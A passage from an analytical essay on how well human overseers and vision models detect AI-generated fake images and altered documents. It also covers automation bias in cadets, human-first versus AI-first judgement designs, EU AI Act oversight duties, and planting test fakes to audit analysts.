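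The lesson probably worked, but it mainly helped analysts catch fakes. The published intervals are for a different comparison from the one needed here, but their width suggests that 32 people are too few to settle much.

The lesson made analysts' judgments more useful to an overseer, especially when they judged a picture to be real. Suppose a picture has a 50% chance of being fake. If an analyst calls it real, that chance falls to about 26% without the lesson and about 18% with it. If the analyst calls it fake, the chance rises to 68% without the lesson and 72% with it.

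Before the lesson, the analysts did about as well as members of the public had done on a larger set of similar images. Working in intelligence evidently doesn't teach people to spot AI-generated faces.

The gain may not last. The researchers tested people straight after the lesson but not later. The fakes came from the 2024 versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly, and developers have since worked to remove garbled lettering and extra fingers. An organisation that teaches these cues needs to update its examples as often as the generators change.

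All the pictures showed people, which limits what the experiment implies for satellite images, where analysts can't check hands, teeth or skin. Lessons about shadows and about things that couldn't work might carry over, since a fake satellite image could show a road that ends in a wall, but nobody has shown that they do. The fakes were also entirely invented, whereas the forger of the Qatar radar picture started from a real image. The experiment does show that an organisation can test its own analysts in 90 minutes, and the same design would work with overhead pictures.

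### Photographs of damage and altered sick notes

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested people on the kind of picture that turns up in insurance claims and consumer disputes. They collected 200 real photographs of things such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators each made a fake from the description, giving 1,200 fakes.

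The 136 participants had no forensic training. Each judged ten real and ten fake pictures and could not zoom in. They were right 64.8% of the time, missing 34.6% of the fakes and mistaking 35.8% of the real photographs for fakes. The generator mattered far more than the subject. Participants caught 93% of fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

Tan and colleagues call the second figure indistinguishable from chance. That slightly understates the participants' performance, because they called only 35.8% of real photographs fake. They were therefore about 1.35 times as likely to call one of these fakes fake as to call a real photograph fake. If an image had a 50% chance of being fake, a participant's judgment that it was fake would raise that chance to about 58%, which is very little to act on.

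The team gave the same pictures to four models that can read images: GPT-5.1, Qwen3-VL and two versions of Gemini 3. None called a real photograph fake. On average they caught 44% of the fakes, but only 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Newer models may do better, but the fakes they have to detect will also be newer.

A model's flag was therefore much stronger evidence than a person's, but the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that a picture was real. Making no errors on 200 real photographs is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. In a set of 10,000 pictures with 100 fakes, that rate would produce about 148 false alarms alongside 44 correct flags. The Oak Ridge detectors had the same base-rate problem.

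People and models also failed on different pictures. One participant rejected a fake photo of burnt toast served beside freshly cut tomatoes because nobody would plate burnt food that way. All four models found its crumbs and light convincing and accepted it. But people also called 51.3% of real receipts fake, often because of the creases and warping that thermal paper gets in a pocket. Training for human overseers should include many genuine items that look odd.

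More time did not seem to help. The quickest fifth of judgements, with a median of 12 seconds, were right 72% of the time, and the slowest fifth, with a median of about two minutes, were right 60.6% of the time. This suggests that after a minute with a picture, it is better to look for another source than to keep looking at the picture. It doesn't show that rushing is harmless, because people probably spent longer on the harder pictures.

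People had even fewer clues when checking documents. Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, asked 116 people to imagine they were teaching assistants checking doctors' notes from students who had missed an exam. Each saw three unaltered notes and three in which AI had changed a detail, such as a name or a date. They flagged 35.9% of the altered notes, and 46.1% of all judgements were correct.

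Those figures imply that they also flagged about 44% of the unaltered notes, so they flagged unaltered notes very slightly more often than altered ones. The unaltered notes were templates from the web, some with placeholder names such as John Doe, and AI may have made the altered versions look more normal by filling in plausible names. Yadav and Yadav also used only the cleanest alterations. The result is a poor guide to how often people fall for an average forgery, but it illustrates a limit that training can't remove. If the only change is from one ordinary date to another, nothing on the page looks wrong, and the reader has to telephone the clinic to check.

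### Cadets and wrong advice

Besides spotting fakes, an overseer has to disagree with the machine when it is wrong and agree when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

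Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had a guide to wing, wing tip and tail shapes. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, five easier and five harder. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

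The results for automation bias come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%, but those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. In a model limited to rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

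Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets.

The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is undue distrust of a machine's advice, and it can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected correct information from the ship's computer in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. They report aversion rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

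The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The counts appear to include everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, and many of those people must have been right already. Someone who picks "enemy", gets the same answer from the AI and doesn't change it isn't showing distrust. A better measure would count only the people whose first answer was wrong.

The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions under pressure, which may have helped. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model still finds a gap after adjusting for practice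 scores, but it can't adjust for every difference between cadets and civilians.

The experiment probably also made bad advice easier to resist than it would be at work, because the adviser was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its quality varies. A target reviewer who has seen the software be right 500 times and has only minutes for each decision has a harder task than a cadet who has just caught two of its mistakes.

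More fundamentally, the aircraft pictures were genuine, so a cadet who doubted the AI could look at the tail again and find the right answer. If someone had forged the picture, a careful cadet and a good AI would have agreed on the wrong aircraft.

### Who should answer first

Most decision aids show a verdict first, and the person then accepts or rejects it. The alternative is to collect the person's judgement before they see the machine's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and one set of deepfake videos.

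In their alternative, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. With human accuracy h and AI accuracy a, and assuming that the errors are independent, the chance of a correct decision is:

*h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h*

The three terms are the probabilities that the first person and the AI are both right, that only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and that only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%.

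In the usual arrangement, accuracy depends on how people respond to advice that contradicts them. In the datasets, people adopted such advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. With the same accuracies as before, the final decision would be correct about 75% of the time (0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082).

The actual advantage was smaller, because people and machines tend to find the same cases difficult. Separate judgements beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall, but required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. They still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with an AI that explained its advice, and did worse in three. Those three were all on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, so a second person breaking ties was effectively guessing and didn't help.

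The average advantage of separate judgements is a poor guide to how they would perform on forged evidence, because it depends on how often the AI is right. Separate judgements were 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so separate judgements were more accurate overall. On these figures, their advantage would disappear if the AI were wrong in about 47% of cases. A forger chooses which cases the AI gets wrong, and the models in the legal-evidence test misjudged 94% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

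A vote is therefore a bad way to decide whether a picture is genuine. It would be safer to have a person and a model judge it separately, then look for another source if either flags it. If the person's misses were independent of the model's for each generator, the detection rates from the legal-evidence test imply that the pair would catch about 74% of the fakes, compared with 65% for the person alone. The models never flagged a real photograph in that test, so adding one would not change the number of false alarms. For the hardest generator, though, the pair would catch only about 51% of the fakes.

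Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. All four models in that test missed the same 38.8% of fakes, about four times the share expected with independent errors. The majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2% of the pictures.

Berger and colleagues are right that people should commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. This takes little effort and records what the person thought. But if an organisation can afford a second reviewer, that person will usually add more by looking at last week's image of the same place than by giving another opinion on the suspicious image.

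### Oversight in the research and in law

Few researchers have tested human oversight against deliberate deception. In their review, Palmieri and colleagues divided intelligence and investigation work into nine areas. They found proposals for human oversight in five, partial tests of it in three, and tests against adversarial content in none. Experts selected the review's 74 studies, 14 of which had nothing to do with intelligence, so a broader search might find exceptions. The study in which ten security professionals accepted most of the fake threat reports comes close to being one, but the professionals had no decision aid to oversee.

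The EU has nevertheless made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software the police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

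Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a street, Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the law lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

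The law excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover an army's targeting software, even if that software helps to kill people, but a police force using similar software to assess evidence would have to comply.

Article 14 is sensible but incomplete. Minab is a fair example of why the power to reverse a recommendation matters, but an overseer can have a stop button, understand automation bias and still accept every good forgery. The article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so an organisation could meet its wording without ever finding out how many its overseers miss.

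### Planting fakes in an analyst's work

Airport security uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. An organisation with a decision aid could, without much difficulty, insert fabricated evidence in the same way to test whether its overseers notice it.

Suppose 20 analysts handle 20,000 items over ten weeks. A small, separate test team plants 200 fakes among the items. Some are real satellite pictures with an aircraft added or removed, and others are fully generated scenes, genuine photographs with false dates, or forged documents. The team also selects 200 genuine items whose origins it has confirmed, including some that look odd. It saves and compresses these in the same way as the fakes, so analysts can't tell them apart by file format.

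Every fake should be one that analysts could expose by checking another source, such as an archived picture or an issuer who answers the phone. Otherwise the test measures only how well they spot fakes by eye. Analysts should be able to answer "real", "fake" or "needs another source", and the last answer should count as catching the fake if they then check one.

The fakes have to pass through the decision aid as well, so that analysts see the confident recommendation that a real forgery would produce. This is dangerous because test data can be mistaken for real data, as in 1979, when a test attack reached NORAD's live screens and fighters took off. The software must therefore block any recommendation that used a planted item from leaving the test group, and the team must afterwards delete every summary and database entry that came from it. If the organisation can't trace all of those, its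 records have a worrying gap and it isn't ready to run the test on a live system.

The test can also compare arrangements. For a random half of the items, analysts see the AI's verdict first, and for the other half they answer before seeing it. The results might look like this:

| Invented results | AI's verdict first | Analyst answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fakes missed | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
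| Genuine items rejected | 297 of 9,900 (3%) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 20 | 15 |

Answering first catches 15 more fakes, but with only 100 in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 28 points. It also causes 198 more wrong rejections, or about 13 for each extra fake caught. If real fakes are ten times rarer than planted ones, that rises to about 130 wrong rejections for each extra fake caught. That rate may be well worth accepting before an air strike and far too high for a routine map update. A test that counted only missed fakes would leave out the wrong rejections and give a perfect score to an analyst who rejected everything.

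Some of the rejections counted as wrong may be right, because nobody has confirmed that the other 19,600 items are genuine. The test team should investigate a sample of them. The 200 confirmed items avoid this problem but give a less precise figure for false alarms.

Analysts should know that tests happen but not when. They should also get their results, although feedback helps less than expected. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (*Fooling the Mind Twice*, 2026) showed 110 people two sets of 40 videos, told them after each judgement whether the video was fake, then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set and from 60% to 68% on the other. People missed fewer fakes but rejected as many real videos as before, and they reversed roughly three in ten of their judgements, sometimes from right to wrong. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 points.

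Some of that improvement could come from analysts remembering particular videos, so each round should use new planted fakes. The rounds should also include fakes from generators whose output the analysts haven't seen, with separate results for each kind of fake. A team that misses 30% overall might be catching nearly every false date but missing most of the added aircraft. Its manager could then require a second image whenever a recommendation depends on an aircraft, without changing the rest of the team's work.
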